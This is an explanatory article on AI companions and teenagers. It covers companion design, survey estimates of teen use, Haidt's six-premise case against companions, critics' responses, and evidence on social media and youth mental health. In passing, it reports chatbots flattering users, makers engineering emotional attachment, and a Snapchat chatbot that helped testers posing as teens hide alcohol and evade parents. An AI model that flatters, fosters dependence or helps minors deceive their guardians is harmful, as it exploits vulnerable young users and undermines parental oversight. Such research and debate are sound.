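# AI companions and adolescents: one-way relationships, engagement and manipulation

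## What AI companions are and how many young people use them

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or marketed to keep up a personal relationship with its user over time. It may play a friend, a confidant, a romantic partner or a character from a television series. Character.AI and Replika are among the best known. Adolescents (people aged roughly 10 to 19) quickly took up chatbots of all kinds after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. By 2025, parents, researchers and legislators were arguing over how these conversations affect minors (people under 18).

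Published estimates of how many US teenagers talk to chatbots for company range from about one in ten to nearly three in four. Most of the difference comes from what each survey counted as a companion.

### How a companion is built

AI companions run on a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict which word or part of a word is likely to come next. The program adds that piece to the text, then repeats the process with the longer text. Developers train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers so that it answers questions usefully. A chatbot combines this model with software that sends it the conversation so far and displays its replies.

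The model itself retains nothing of the conversation between replies, so anything meant to influence a reply has to be in the text the software sends it. The user sees only part of that text. The companion's maker uses the hidden part for a persona, which is a written description of a character, such as a shy 19-year-old guitarist who teases the user and has a crush on her. The model replies in keeping with the description. Many companion apps let users write the persona themselves.

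Memory works in much the same way. The software saves notes or summaries from earlier talks, selects those that look relevant and inserts them ahead of the new conversation. If a girl mentions in March that her dog is ill, a stored note allows the character to ask about the dog in April. Other programs can add a voice or a face by turning speech into text, text into speech, and a still picture into a moving one.

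These parts are not unique to companions. The same model can run a homework helper and a simulated boyfriend, and the difference may be a page of instructions. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026), which drew on consultations with AI companies and child development specialists, lists the settings that matter, including persona, memory, how readily the chatbot validates what the user says, and how often it reminds the user that it is not a person. Changing these settings can turn the same system from something like a tool into something like a partner.

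### Companion apps, general-purpose chatbots and toys

Surveys and news reports tend to group together several quite different products. Character.AI, Replika, Nomi and CHAI sell companionship itself. Robb and Mann (2025) report that in mid-2025 some companion apps described themselves as for adults but checked this only by asking users their age, while Character.AI openly accepted users from 13. Their report, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, presents a much-quoted survey by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates media for families and campaigns for children's safety online.

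ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are general-purpose chatbots that some people also use for company. The minimum age is 13 for ChatGPT and 18 for Claude, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). Meta's products fall between general-purpose chatbots and AI companions. *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025), submitted to a US Senate subcommittee on behalf of Common Sense Media, describes how Instagram listed Meta's AI characters alongside real people's accounts in a teenager's direct messages.

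Some toymakers also put chatbots in dolls or plush animals, which small children can talk to without a screen. The definition Common Sense Media showed its respondents in 2025 does not mention toys, and neither do the examples in the main survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Both surveys therefore probably left out children who use chatbots only in toys.

Torney's testimony defines AI companions by use, and counts ChatGPT as one whenever someone turns to it for emotional support. There is a good reason for this, since a general chatbot, as Neugnot-Cerioli puts it, "can become a companion in private". But it also means that the same product can become a companion and stop being one in a single evening, as a boy moves from his chemistry homework to his parents' divorce and back. If a survey asks him only whether he has "used an AI companion", he has to guess at the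 answer. It is clearer to separate the product from the activity. Below, "companion use" means talking to any chatbot for friendship, emotional support or romance, whatever its maker built it for.

### What the surveys counted

The most quoted figure is that 72% of US teenagers have used an AI companion. Robb and Mann report it from a nationally representative survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17, conducted in April and May 2025. In that survey, 52% used companions at least a few times a month, including 13% who used them daily. Common Sense Media's press release, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), called using companions "mainstream teen behavior".

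Before answering, the teenagers read a definition of AI companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", for example to chat about one's day or "anything on your mind". Character.AI and Replika were given as examples, but using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could also count. The definition excluded homework helpers and voice assistants that only answer questions.

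In Pew's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025), 64% of 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 said they had used an AI chatbot "like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai". The survey ran from 25 September to 9 October 2025. Overall, 28% of the teenagers used a chatbot every day, including 16% who did so several times a day or almost constantly.

These two results are hard to reconcile. Everyone who has used an AI companion has used a chatbot, so Pew's share should be larger, especially since Pew asked some five months later, when use had if anything grown. Instead, it is eight points lower. Pew's margin of error is 3.3 percentage points, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap. More probably, many teenagers interpreted the long definition broadly and said yes because they had chatted with ChatGPT. Robb and Mann's data support this explanation, since 46% of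 their respondents said that they used or viewed AI companions as "a tool or program". Users most often said they used them for entertainment (30%) or out of curiosity about the technology (28%).

Pew also asked about six chatbots by name. It found that 59% of teenagers used ChatGPT, 23% used Gemini and 20% used Meta AI, while 9% used Character.ai, the only one of the six sold for companionship. Character.ai's share was 14% in households with incomes under $75,000 and 7% in richer ones. Pew did not ask about Replika or its smaller rivals, so the share using any companion app is at least 9%. Still, the large gap between 9% and the widely cited 72% implies that most of the teenagers counted in the higher figure had general-purpose chatbots in mind.

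Questions about purpose bring the surveys much closer to each other. A third of Robb and Mann's sample (33%) used companions for some kind of social interaction or relationship:

- 18% for conversation or social practice
- 12% for emotional or mental health support
- 12% for role-play
- 9% as a friend or best friend
- 8% for romantic or flirtatious exchanges

McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, asked Pew's autumn 2025 sample what they had ever used chatbots for. Of these teenagers, 57% said searching for information, 54% schoolwork, 16% casual conversation and 12% emotional support or advice. Both surveys therefore found 12% for emotional support, even though their headline figures cannot both be correct measures of the same thing. That is probably the most reliable estimate for US teenagers in 2025, though it may be low, because Pew recruited the teenagers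 through their parents and some will have hesitated to admit confiding in a chatbot.

Even the narrower question is sensitive to phrasing. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. This time the survey gave a neutral definition of AI in general and asked "How often do you use AI for...?" Among the children who used AI, 37% had at some point used it for "discussing your feelings or personal problems", and 5% did so daily. The 37% amounts to a little under a third of all children in the sample. Part of the difference from Pew's 12% may be real growth over half a year. But "discussing your feelings" is broader than getting support, and a scale that includes "less than once a month" encourages people to report things they did once. Asked whom they would go to first with their feelings, 56% of all the children chose a trusted adult,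 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot.

Estimates of how many young people use AI for companionship depend on what counts as companionship, even within a single study. The Jed Foundation (JED), a US mental health nonprofit, surveyed more than 5,500 pupils between October 2025 and April 2026. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reported that nearly two-thirds of them used chatbots not only for schoolwork but also for company or in moments of stress, anxiety or loneliness. JED's preview of the same research, published in summer 2026, reported separately that nearly a third used AI for advice on relationships or solving problems, and that more than one in ten talked to it for companionship. A pupil who asks ChatGPT about his grades because he is worried before a test would count among the two-thirds, but not among those who talked to it for companionship. The pupils came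 from 21 schools and districts already enrolled in JED's programmes, so these percentages do not describe the country as a whole.

### Younger children, and Britain

*Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) is the newest national survey in the United States and covers 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute, which belongs to Common Sense Media, published it on 27 October 2026. In their free time, 65% had used a chatbot or companion. Among teenagers, 77% had, and 47% did so every week. More than a third of nine-year-olds had used one, although the most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13. Because the survey combined chatbots and companions in one category, it cannot show whether companion use rose or fell after 2025. Only 11% of the teenagers who used AI said they enjoyed it "a lot", and the gap between use and enjoyment was wider for AI than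 for any other screen medium in the survey.

British figures look similar. Neugnot-Cerioli cites a 2025 survey of 1,000 children aged 9 to 17 by Internet Matters, a UK online safety organisation, in which 64% had used a chatbot, most of them for schoolwork and information. ChatGPT was the most used there too. In the same survey, 35% said that chatting with a chatbot felt like "talking to a friend", rising to 50% among children with special educational needs or a physical or mental condition that required professional help. Unlike the American questions about products and purposes, this one is about a feeling, so it can identify children who never went looking for company.

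### Advice about mental health

Turning to chatbots for emotional advice has been measured better than other forms of companion use. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and asked whether they had ever turned to a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Of the whole sample, 19.2% said they had. The same team had found 13.1% a year earlier, using slightly different wording.

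People aged 18 or older made up two-fifths of the weighted sample, and the habit was most common among them, at 24.1%. The weights imply a rate of about 16% among those aged 12 to 17, not far from the 12% of teenagers who told Pew they get emotional support from chatbots. Other data also seem to show higher rates among young adults than among teenagers. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which the share of young adults getting this support was well above the teenage figure from a few months earlier.

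Most of this use was occasional. Of those who had sought such advice, 43% did so at least monthly and 5.8% daily or almost daily. The daily or almost daily users were about 1% of everyone surveyed. Across the population that would be several hundred thousand people, but the estimate is based on perhaps ten responses. More than nine in ten users found the advice somewhat or very helpful, though McBain and colleagues point out that this may partly reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter. 63% of users had told nobody that they were seeking advice this way.

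The Jed Foundation and the research company Surgo Health surveyed more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24 and found that 12% had used generative AI for their mental health. Of that group, 69% used tools not designed for that purpose, and 65% said they had turned to AI because they had no one they trusted to confide in.

### Time spent

After eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, the company said that teenagers spend on average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The Youth AI Safety Institute, however, found that young people who had used AI on the day before the survey had spent about an hour with it.

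Both sources can be right. A girl who talks to ChatGPT for an hour every fourth day averages 15 minutes a day, and the institute counted time on all chatbots. OpenAI's second claim is also compatible with companion use, since someone who revises for an exam with ChatGPT and later tells it about a break-up is among the nine in ten. Neither source shows how use is distributed. If a few per cent of teenagers talk to a chatbot for hours each night, they would barely change an average over millions of users, yet the public argument is mostly about them.

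### The worry

Neugnot-Cerioli expects adolescents to treat conversational systems as social partners whether or not developers intend it. She fears that a partner that is always available and nearly always agrees will crowd out friendships in which young people have to face disagreement, embarrassment and rejection, and learn from them. Torney makes the harsher charge that companies engineer emotional attachment to keep users on the platform, and that teenagers are the easiest to keep because they crave approval from their peers. The combined worry is that a machine with no feelings and nothing at stake, run by a firm that may profit from longer conversations, could shape adolescents' attachments and opinions while both are still forming, in exchanges that parents and teachers do not see.

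## The argument that AI companions repeat and deepen the harm of social media

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, is the best-known critic of social media for the young. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), he blamed the rise in adolescent anxiety and depression after about 2010 on childhood moving onto phones. He expects AI to be worse. In *Parenting in an AI revolution*, a Brookings interview from October 2026, he explained why he sees AI as the largest disrupter of childhood yet. Mattingly's *Expert Warns of Next Online Danger Coming for Kids* quotes him as telling USA Today that AI will take social media's "pathways of harm" and "multiply them".

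Haidt developed his case against AI companions in three texts between 2023 and 2026. The first was mostly about something else.

### From feeds to artificial friends

In *AI Is About to Make Social Media (Much) More Toxic* (2023), Jonathan Haidt and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted four threats from AI on social media platforms such as Instagram and TikTok: a flood of fake and worthless content, skilful manipulation of individuals, greater harm to adolescents, and stronger authoritarian governments.

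Haidt and Schmidt explained the second threat by comparing it to a casino. Slot machines already use dozens of psychological tricks to keep people playing. A casino could go further if it could build a separate machine for each customer, with pictures, music and payouts that suit that person's weaknesses. Social media feeds, they wrote, already do much the same. The casino could then add witty, attractive staff who know each customer's tastes from a detailed profile and work to win the customer's trust and money. Haidt and Schmidt cited Replika as an example of how close this was. They argued that children would be easier to manipulate than adults because the part of the brain that restrains impulses is still immature. They also expected commercial incentives to favour artificial friends that indulge users and "never ask anything of them at all".

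They offered little evidence about chatbots and children. They cited a journalist and a researcher who, posing as teenagers, had persuaded Snapchat's new chatbot to help them hide the smell of alcohol and move the app to a device their parents would not know about. None of the five reforms they proposed was specific to companions. The one aimed at children would have raised the age of "internet adulthood" from 13 to 16.

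In November 2025, Haidt addressed parents directly in his newsletter, After Babel, with *Don't Give Your Child Any AI Companions*. He extended the advice in the title to chatbot toys and argued that, as a general rule, people should assume that technologies that radically alter childhood are "harmful until demonstrated to be safe". He also made a prediction he had not made in 2023, writing that "we can be confident" that chatbots will replace the human relationships children need rather than add to them.

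The research summary at the end of the same post gives little ground for that confidence. The literature is "still very sparse". Some studies link heavy companion use with lower well-being. Several short studies found benefits such as less loneliness, though usually compared with watching YouTube or being alone, and none showed lasting effects either way. The confidence presumably comes instead from what Haidt thinks social media did and what he thinks children need.

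He set out that view in *Why You Should Be a Techno-Skeptic*, an April 2026 TED talk. He said that people are "ultrasocial" and bond physically, by eating together, laughing, touching or walking in step. One of the talk's three principles is to beware of artificial relationships for minors, and not to give them anything that conveys that it understands or cares about them. He supported it with two new arguments.

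The first concerns small children. Haidt argued that because a chatbot in a teddy bear always responds, while parents are often busy, a child's attachment system (the instincts that tie a child to its caregivers) "may well" fix on the toy. He cited no study of this, and the argument does not apply as easily to a 15-year-old, whose first attachments formed long ago.

For his second objection, he granted for the sake of argument that machines could make excellent friends and partners. People would then no longer have to depend on one another, and so "nobody depends on us". This objection applies even if the companion never flatters or deceives anyone. It fits what Haidt told the World Economic Forum, that happiness comes largely from the right relationships, including strong ties to other people. But it describes a world in which machines do most of what friends now do for each other, and a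 girl who talks to a companion for an hour a week may still have a little brother who relies on her.

### The argument in six premises

Haidt has never set the argument out as a list. Put together from the three texts, it runs as follows:

1. Social media harmed adolescents on a large scale.
2. Companies make AI companions under the same commercial incentives.
3. Companions act on relationships directly, and can influence their users with more skill than a feed can.
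4. Adolescents are especially susceptible to this influence.
5. The bond with a companion is one-way, and it displaces bonds with people.
6. The makers of such a product must prove it safe before minors use it. Critics do not have to prove it harmful first.

The conclusion is that minors should not have AI companions until the makers have supplied that proof.

The argument depends mainly on premise 6. No maker has shown that years of companion use are safe for adolescents, so a reader who accepts the premise needs only some reason to think that it covers companions. Haidt's test is whether a technology radically alters childhood. Companions seem clearly to meet it if we go by the Common Sense Media figure of 72% of teenagers, which he quoted in the November post, but less clearly if we go by the 12% who turn to chatbots for emotional support. A reader who rejects premise 6, perhaps because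 it would also have held back many harmless inventions, needs good evidence for premises 3 to 5 to show that harm is likely.

The argument can survive without premise 1, because companions might harm adolescents even if social media never had. But Haidt would lose his claim that these companies "have earned our distrust" and his main example of the harm that waiting can do. The computer scientist Cal Newport relies on premise 1 more heavily. In *What's Worrying Jonathan Haidt Now?*, he argues that because Haidt was right about smartphones, his next worries deserve to be taken seriously. This gives anyone who doubts Haidt about smartphones no independent reason to take those worries seriously.

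Haidt himself dropped premise 2 when he imagined machines that make excellent friends. In the argument, it explains why companies would not fix a harmful product unprompted. In an introduction to a chapter by the historian David Courtwright, Haidt and the researcher Zach Rausch use Courtwright's term "limbic capitalism" for industries that profit by stimulating the brain's reward and emotion systems (Haidt, 2026). They expect AI to intensify limbic capitalism because AI companies have to earn back enormous sums for their investors.

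Premise 3 contains two claims. The first, that companions act on relationships, is true almost by definition. The second, that they influence people with unusual skill, needs empirical evidence. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests that a companion may gain more power over a user's behaviour by adapting to the user's personality and tastes, but the paper is conceptual and does not test this idea. Premise 4 limits the argument to minors. Without it, the other premises would also count against companions for adults.

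Premise 5 combines two ideas, "one-way" and "displaces", that need separating. A one-way bond need not be harmful. Children love characters in novels who can't love them back, and few parents mind. The harm would come from displacement, and only studies of how young people spend their time and whom they confide in can show whether displacement happens.

### Other versions of the argument

In August 2025, After Babel published essays on the subject by several other writers. The writers discussed here share Haidt's unease but argue from different premises.

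Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has studied people's attachments to computers for decades, cares most about what conversation does for the person speaking. Her example, in an excerpt reprinted by After Babel, is a love letter. The letter is meant to win somebody over, but writing it also helps the writer find out what they feel, and a person who edits a chatbot's draft misses that chance. Turkle's argument does not depend on an epidemic of mental illness, and it applies to 50-year-olds as much as to 15-year-olds. It also offers legislators little guidance, since the remedies in the excerpt are dinners with friends and family and phone-free places such as the kitchen and the classroom.

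Mandy McLean, a former high school teacher who founded a company that uses AI to analyse classroom discussions, calls the danger "emotional offloading" in *First We Gave AI Our Tasks. Now We're Giving It Our Hearts*. Pupils already hand over thinking to chatbots, and she fears they will also turn to them for comfort and intimacy, and so get too little practice at empathy and conflict. She concedes that a chatbot that listens without judging can feel like a lifeline to someone isolated. She recommends no access before 18 because of companions' "current design and lack of safeguards", so a better design could in principle change that recommendation.

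Kristina Lerman and David Chu are the least certain of the group. In the passage After Babel quotes, they worry about resilience, empathy and tolerance for complexity, but they leave open whether emotionally responsive machines will support or erode people's ability to connect. They write that the outcome "depends on the choices we make now", which is a reason to regulate design but isn't enough to support Haidt's conclusion.

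In *We Are Rushing Into the Same Mistakes We Made With Social Media*, Seton Hall University law professor Gaia Bernstein argues that outsiders have only a brief period in which they can still influence a new technology's design and business model. In 2025, companion makers' business models were still changing and children were not yet as invested in companions as in social media, so rules would meet less resistance than later. She admits that early rules may cut off benefits nobody has discovered yet, but thinks societies usually regulate too late.

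In 2025 Bernstein wanted to adapt the laws that US states had written for social media. *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026) proposes a stricter approach modelled on the regulation of drugs and medical devices, with approval before sale and recall of products already on the market. She divides the harm into three layers: missing guardrails, design that fosters dependence, and disruption of social skills. She argues that one company cannot fix this alone, because it would lose users to its rivals if it made its chatbot less absorbing. Premise 1 matters more to her than to Haidt, because she uses the harm of social media to justify ending the exemption that has let information technology reach the market without proof of safety. She also chose her figures more carefully in 2026, replacing the 72% she had quoted in 2025 with Pew's lower figure for chatbots of any kind and Robb and Mann's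 figure for personal interactions.

### Aliens as playmates

In the November post, Haidt asks readers to imagine that intelligent aliens landed tomorrow and seemed to want to help. He asks whether parents would immediately send their children to play with the aliens, or let adolescents fall in love with them. He expects parents would wait until they were highly confident that the aliens were safe. He had used a similar image in *The Anxious Generation*, where, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, he compared the phone-based childhood to sending "Gen Z to grow up on Mars".

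The comparison is partly right. Developers train a language model rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so they cannot fully explain its answers, and it may answer the same question differently the next day. A friendly first month with an AI companion is also little evidence of the effects of using it for five years.

Unlike the aliens in Haidt's comparison, which would have their own purposes and be beyond the reach of any court, an AI companion comes from an identifiable company with a fairly obvious motive. The company's engineers can rewrite the persona overnight, and a legislature can order the product off the market. Testers can also hold thousands of conversations with it before any child does, which would probably catch dangerous advice. But they could not learn how years of using a companion affect a 12-year-old, and for slow harm of that kind Haidt's comparison still largely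 holds.

Also, nobody in the story loses anything by waiting, because nobody relies on the aliens yet. But some young people already rely on chatbots, including those who told the Jed Foundation and Surgo Health that they had no one they trusted to confide in. Keeping companions from them may still be right, but they would lose something, at least in the short run.

Intelligent aliens would presumably have minds, so a child and an alien might become real friends, each with something to lose. Haidt says companions, by contrast, have "no morals, no feelings, no shame". The alien comparison can therefore illustrate premise 6, caution before the unknown, but it works against premise 5.

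Newport uses a humbler comparison, writing that letting a child use a chatbot unsupervised is like letting the child talk to "a random drunk at the end of the bar", which may be harmless or may turn dark. If that is the danger, an adult within earshot can deal with it, and Newport does ask for supervision. His objection would not apply to a companion that was always polite and patient, but Haidt's would, because such a companion might replace a friend even more easily.

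### How far the analogy with social media holds

Haidt and Schmidt's original claim was about AI inside social media platforms, so it hardly needed an analogy between the two. Meta's AI characters on Instagram fit that description. Separate apps such as Character.AI and Replika differ enough from social media that each similarity has to be checked.

Companion makers, like social media companies, can profit from keeping users engaged, but their incentives depend on how they make money. Social media companies sell advertising, so they earn more when people spend longer on their platforms. McLean describes most companion platforms as free at first, with delays, message limits and memory lapses that a paid subscription removes. A company that relies on subscriptions earns nothing extra when a subscriber spends longer chatting, and it has to pay for the computing behind each reply. It does profit,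 however, when a user becomes too attached to cancel. Bernstein reports that companion makers are increasingly turning to advertising, which would make their incentives more like those of social media companies.

Some users spend long hours on AI companions, as they do on social media. Character.AI reported soon after its launch that visits averaged about 29 minutes, and that people who had sent a first message spent an average of more than two hours on the platform. McLean, who cites these company figures, does not give separate ones for minors. OpenAI's much lower average for teenagers on ChatGPT suggests that this pattern does not extend to a general-purpose chatbot used mostly for schoolwork.

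AI companions have almost the same weak age limits as social media. Haidt and Schmidt trace these limits to a 1998 US law that held a company responsible for users under 13 only if it had "actual knowledge" of their age, so a child only had to claim to be 13. In mid-2025 McLean registered on Character.AI with a 13-year-old's birth date, although Apple's App Store listed the app for ages 17 and over. She could still talk to three of the four characters she had tried from an adult account.

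Other features of social media have no counterpart in a companion app. On Instagram, a girl posts a photograph and waits for her classmates to like it, and everyone can see how many do. A conversation with a companion has no audience, and nobody ranks her. Comparison with peers and cruelty from them are thought to be among the main ways social media does harm, and a private chat with a machine involves little of either. It does involve simulated affection and constant approval, which Bernstein herself calls novel strategies. If companions harm adolescents, they probably do so by a different route, so the size of social media's effect is a poor guide to the size of theirs, which could be smaller or larger.

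Young people also face less pressure to join companion apps than social media. A boy who stays off the app where his class arranges its weekends will be left out, which makes it hard for one family to refuse social media alone and is a large part of the case for a legal minimum age. He would not miss any social events by staying off Replika, so parents who dislike companions can say no without doing the child much social harm, if they know the child is using one. Bernstein points out that they often won't know, because a child can talk to a chatbot in complete privacy, whereas social media involves other people.

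People who accept the analogy still disagree about its lesson. *AI companions*, from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, argues that rules for social media came too late and urges governments to act while they can. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that many of the nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety copy age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans from social media, where they were ineffective. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. Someone could share this objection to the remedies and still accept Haidt's first five premises.

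In *Jonathan Haidt on Adjusting to Smartphones and Social Media*, a 2024 episode of Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen raised a more basic doubt. He asked whether better technology and ordinary resilience might let children adapt more easily than Haidt thinks. There are faint signs of this with companions, since few of the teenage AI users in the Youth AI Safety Institute's survey enjoyed using AI much. But even if a generation eventually adapts, many of its members may have been harmed at 13, before it did. Haidt thinks this happened with social media, and whether he is right depends on the evidence for premise 1.

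## Social media and adolescent mental health: trends and correlations

Premise 1, that social media harmed adolescents on a large scale, combines two claims that need different evidence. In *Social media is harming adolescents…*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) separate them into two questions. Their "product safety question" is whether social media is reasonably safe for adolescents now, meaning that ordinary use neither substantially raises the risk of depression and anxiety nor regularly exposes young users to serious direct harms such as sexual extortion. Their "historical trends question" is whether the rapid spread of social media in the early 2010s contributed substantially to the rise in mental illness in many Western countries by the mid-2010s.

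Haidt and Rausch conclude that social media is unsafe and that it contributed to the rise in adolescent mental health problems. These are separate claims, because a product may hurt many of its users today even if something else caused most of the increase ten years ago. They complain that executives exploit confusion between the two claims. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that a report by the National Academies of Sciences did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' mental health at the population level. That finding concerns whether social media contributed to the historical rise, and the same report has a long chapter on harms to individuals.

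For the argument about AI companions, whether social media is safe for children matters more than whether it worsened adolescent mental health nationwide. If companies kept offering children an unsafe product, Haidt has reason to distrust them regardless of national trends. He needs the claim about national trends when he presents social media as a disaster for a whole generation.

Haidt and Rausch ask readers to judge whether social media is safe as a jury would in a civil trial, by deciding which answer is more probably right. They argue that wrongly restricting social media would mainly make children wait until 16 to use it, while wrongly declaring it safe would condemn millions to illness and abuse. Their evidence includes a Pew survey in which 25% of US teenage girls and 14% of boys said that social media harms their mental health. In the same survey, 74% of teenagers said it makes them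 feel more connected to their friends' lives. Haidt and Rausch set the benefits aside because teenagers would probably report benefits from alcohol too. That is fair if the question is only whether social media is safe. But their case for a low standard of proof depends on children losing little by waiting, and the benefits affect how much they would lose.

### Where young people became less happy

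Haidt and Rausch's essay is a chapter in a yearly study of wellbeing, and the editors' own chapter in *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026) complicates their account. That chapter uses the Gallup World Poll, which asks people to rate their lives from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best possible) and to say whether they felt worry or sadness during much of the previous day. The table compares people aged 15 to 24 in 2020–2025 with the same age group in 2006–2011.

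| Region | Life rating (0–10) | Share feeling worry | Share feeling sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Canada, Australia, New Zealand | −0.81 | +10 points | +9 points |
| Western Europe | −0.31 | +8 points | +4 points |
| Latin America | +0.26 | +4 points | no change |

Life ratings among people under 25 fell most in the United States and Canada, by 0.98 points, compared with 0.65 in Australia and New Zealand and 0.39 in the UK and Ireland. The fall was smaller in French-speaking Quebec than in the rest of Canada. In 85 of 136 countries, however, people under 25 rated their lives higher in 2023–2025 than in 2006–2010. Gallup's chief executive, Jon Clifton, called this "a trend that deserves attention" in the Wellbeing Research Centre's press release, *World Happiness Report 2026: Complex global picture of social media and happiness* (2026).

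Haidt and Rausch point to a different source, the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests and surveys 15-year-old pupils. Between 2015 and 2018, pupils' life satisfaction fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories and rose significantly only in South Korea. The two sources can both be right, because life satisfaction can fall among 15-year-olds for three years during a longer period in which it rises among people under 25 as a whole. Quoting only one of them, however, gives a misleading picture of worldwide trends.

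Girls fared worse than boys on most measures of life satisfaction. In PISA, girls' satisfaction fell significantly in 41 countries and boys' in 33. The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand now form the only region where young women rate their lives lower than young men do. Clinical figures are more mixed. Pickavance, O'Nions and colleagues (2026), in *Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health*, cite British family doctors' records, in which anxiety among those aged 10 to 16 rose 4.6-fold for girls and 3.5-fold for boys between 2003 and 2018. Self-harm nearly doubled among girls aged 13 to 16 and nearly tripled among boys. In Norway, serious depressive symptoms rose by 60% among girls and 80% among boys between 2007 and 2018. Because fewer boys had these problems initially, a steeper percentage rise can still mean fewer additional cases. The number of cases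 doctors record also rises when more families ask for help.

The amount of social media use explains little of the difference between countries. By 2022, at least nine in ten people under 25 used it in every region in the table. Across 47 countries, Helliwell and colleagues found practically no relation between teenagers' average hours on social media and how happy the young are compared with adults (r = 0.07, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). If social media drove the decline, its effect must depend heavily on how people use it or on the society around them. Data from Latin America give this some support. Users of WhatsApp and Facebook there tend to be more satisfied with their lives, while the results for Instagram, TikTok and X are weaker or negative. The report does not explain why the young were protected in São Paulo but not in Toronto.

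### Life satisfaction by hours of use

Comparisons between individuals fit Haidt's case better. In 2022, PISA asked more than 270,000 pupils in 47 countries how long they browsed social networks on a typical weekday and how satisfied they were with their lives. The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand did not collect the answers on life satisfaction, so the countries with the largest declines are missing. The psychologist Jean Twenge, who has often written with Haidt, and two colleagues analysed the answers in another chapter of the report. These are the average scores out of 10:

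| Hours per weekday | None | Under 1 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls, 47 countries | 6.40 | 6.71 | 6.64 | 6.40 | 6.26 | 6.07 |
| Boys, 47 countries | 7.09 | 7.39 | 7.38 | 7.29 | 7.29 | 7.20 |
| Girls, UK and Ireland | 5.93 | 6.37 | 6.29 | 5.85 | 5.69 | 5.22 |
| Boys, UK and Ireland | 6.79 | 6.85 | 6.87 | 6.67 | 6.56 | 6.32 |

Girls who use social media the most are 0.24 standard deviations less satisfied than girls who use it the least, and the gap for boys is 0.08. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores typically spread around their average.) The gap for girls in the UK and Ireland is 0.46. Boys in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East show no clear drop in satisfaction between the lightest and heaviest users.

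Pupils who never use social media are less satisfied than those who use it a little. Jan-Emmanuel De Neve, an editor of the report, says in the Wellbeing Research Centre's release that people who deliberately stay off social media appear to miss out on some positive effects. He may be right, but poverty, strict parents or having no friends to message could explain both why pupils stay off social media and why they are less satisfied. Only about 6% of girls and 9% of boys reported no use, and a third of these non-users did not use the internet at all.

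Studies of depression find larger differences than studies of life satisfaction. Haidt and Rausch rely on an analysis by Kelly and colleagues of 10,904 British 14-year-olds. Girls who used social media for five or more hours a day were 2.65 times as likely to have clinically relevant depressive symptoms as girls who used it for less than one hour. Haidt and Rausch compare this with ratios of 2.45 for sleeping under seven hours and 1.22 for poverty. None of these ratios is adjusted for other differences between the groups. Sleep is also hard to compare with social media use, because girls who stay up late using social media can count in both groups.

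Pickavance and colleagues surveyed 8,466 pupils aged 12 to 15 in Bradford, northern England, in the school year 2023–24. The median pupil reported using social media for 3.4 hours a day. Among the 5,399 who also answered a questionnaire on anxiety and depression, each extra hour a day was associated with a 1.21% higher symptom score, after the team adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, special educational needs, poverty and the season. The team estimated that, if the whole association were causal, a limit of three hours a day would reduce the share of pupils with symptoms above the clinical threshold from 10.7% to 9.5%, or by about 13 pupils in a school of 1,000. They call this reduction potentially meaningful but stress that they have no strong evidence of causation. Amy Orben, one of the researchers Haidt most often argues with, is a co-author.

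### Which comes first

Social media use can correlate with depression without causing it. One possible reason is confounding, in which a third factor causes both. A girl whose parents fight every evening may retreat to her phone and also become depressed, but she would have become depressed even without the phone. Researchers can adjust for such factors only if they measure them. The Bradford team adjusted for poverty but not for conflict at home or bullying at school.

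The other possibility is reverse causation, in which a boy who is already depressed stops seeing friends and fills the time with TikTok. Helliwell and colleagues think this probably happens, and that allowing for it would make the decline in life satisfaction at high hours of use less steep. Causation can also run in both directions, if the boy's hours on TikTok then make him feel worse.

Longitudinal studies, which survey the same people repeatedly, can help show whether changes in social media use or in mental health came first. Haidt and Rausch cite a study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15 in which heavy social media use predicted later symptoms of depression and anxiety. In a large US study of brain development, increases in social media use preceded increases in depressive symptoms. A separate analysis of the same children found that earlier depression and anxiety did not predict later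 use.

The psychologist Candice Odgers, Haidt's most prominent critic, wrote in *Nature* that when studies find associations over time, they suggest that young people who already have mental health problems use the platforms more often or differently. Haidt and Rausch reply that none of the three studies she cites supports this. By their account, one measured emailing and messaging instead of time on social media, and another did not find that distress predicted later use. The third found that depression predicted later use, but only among girls, and they say it also contained evidence for the opposite direction.

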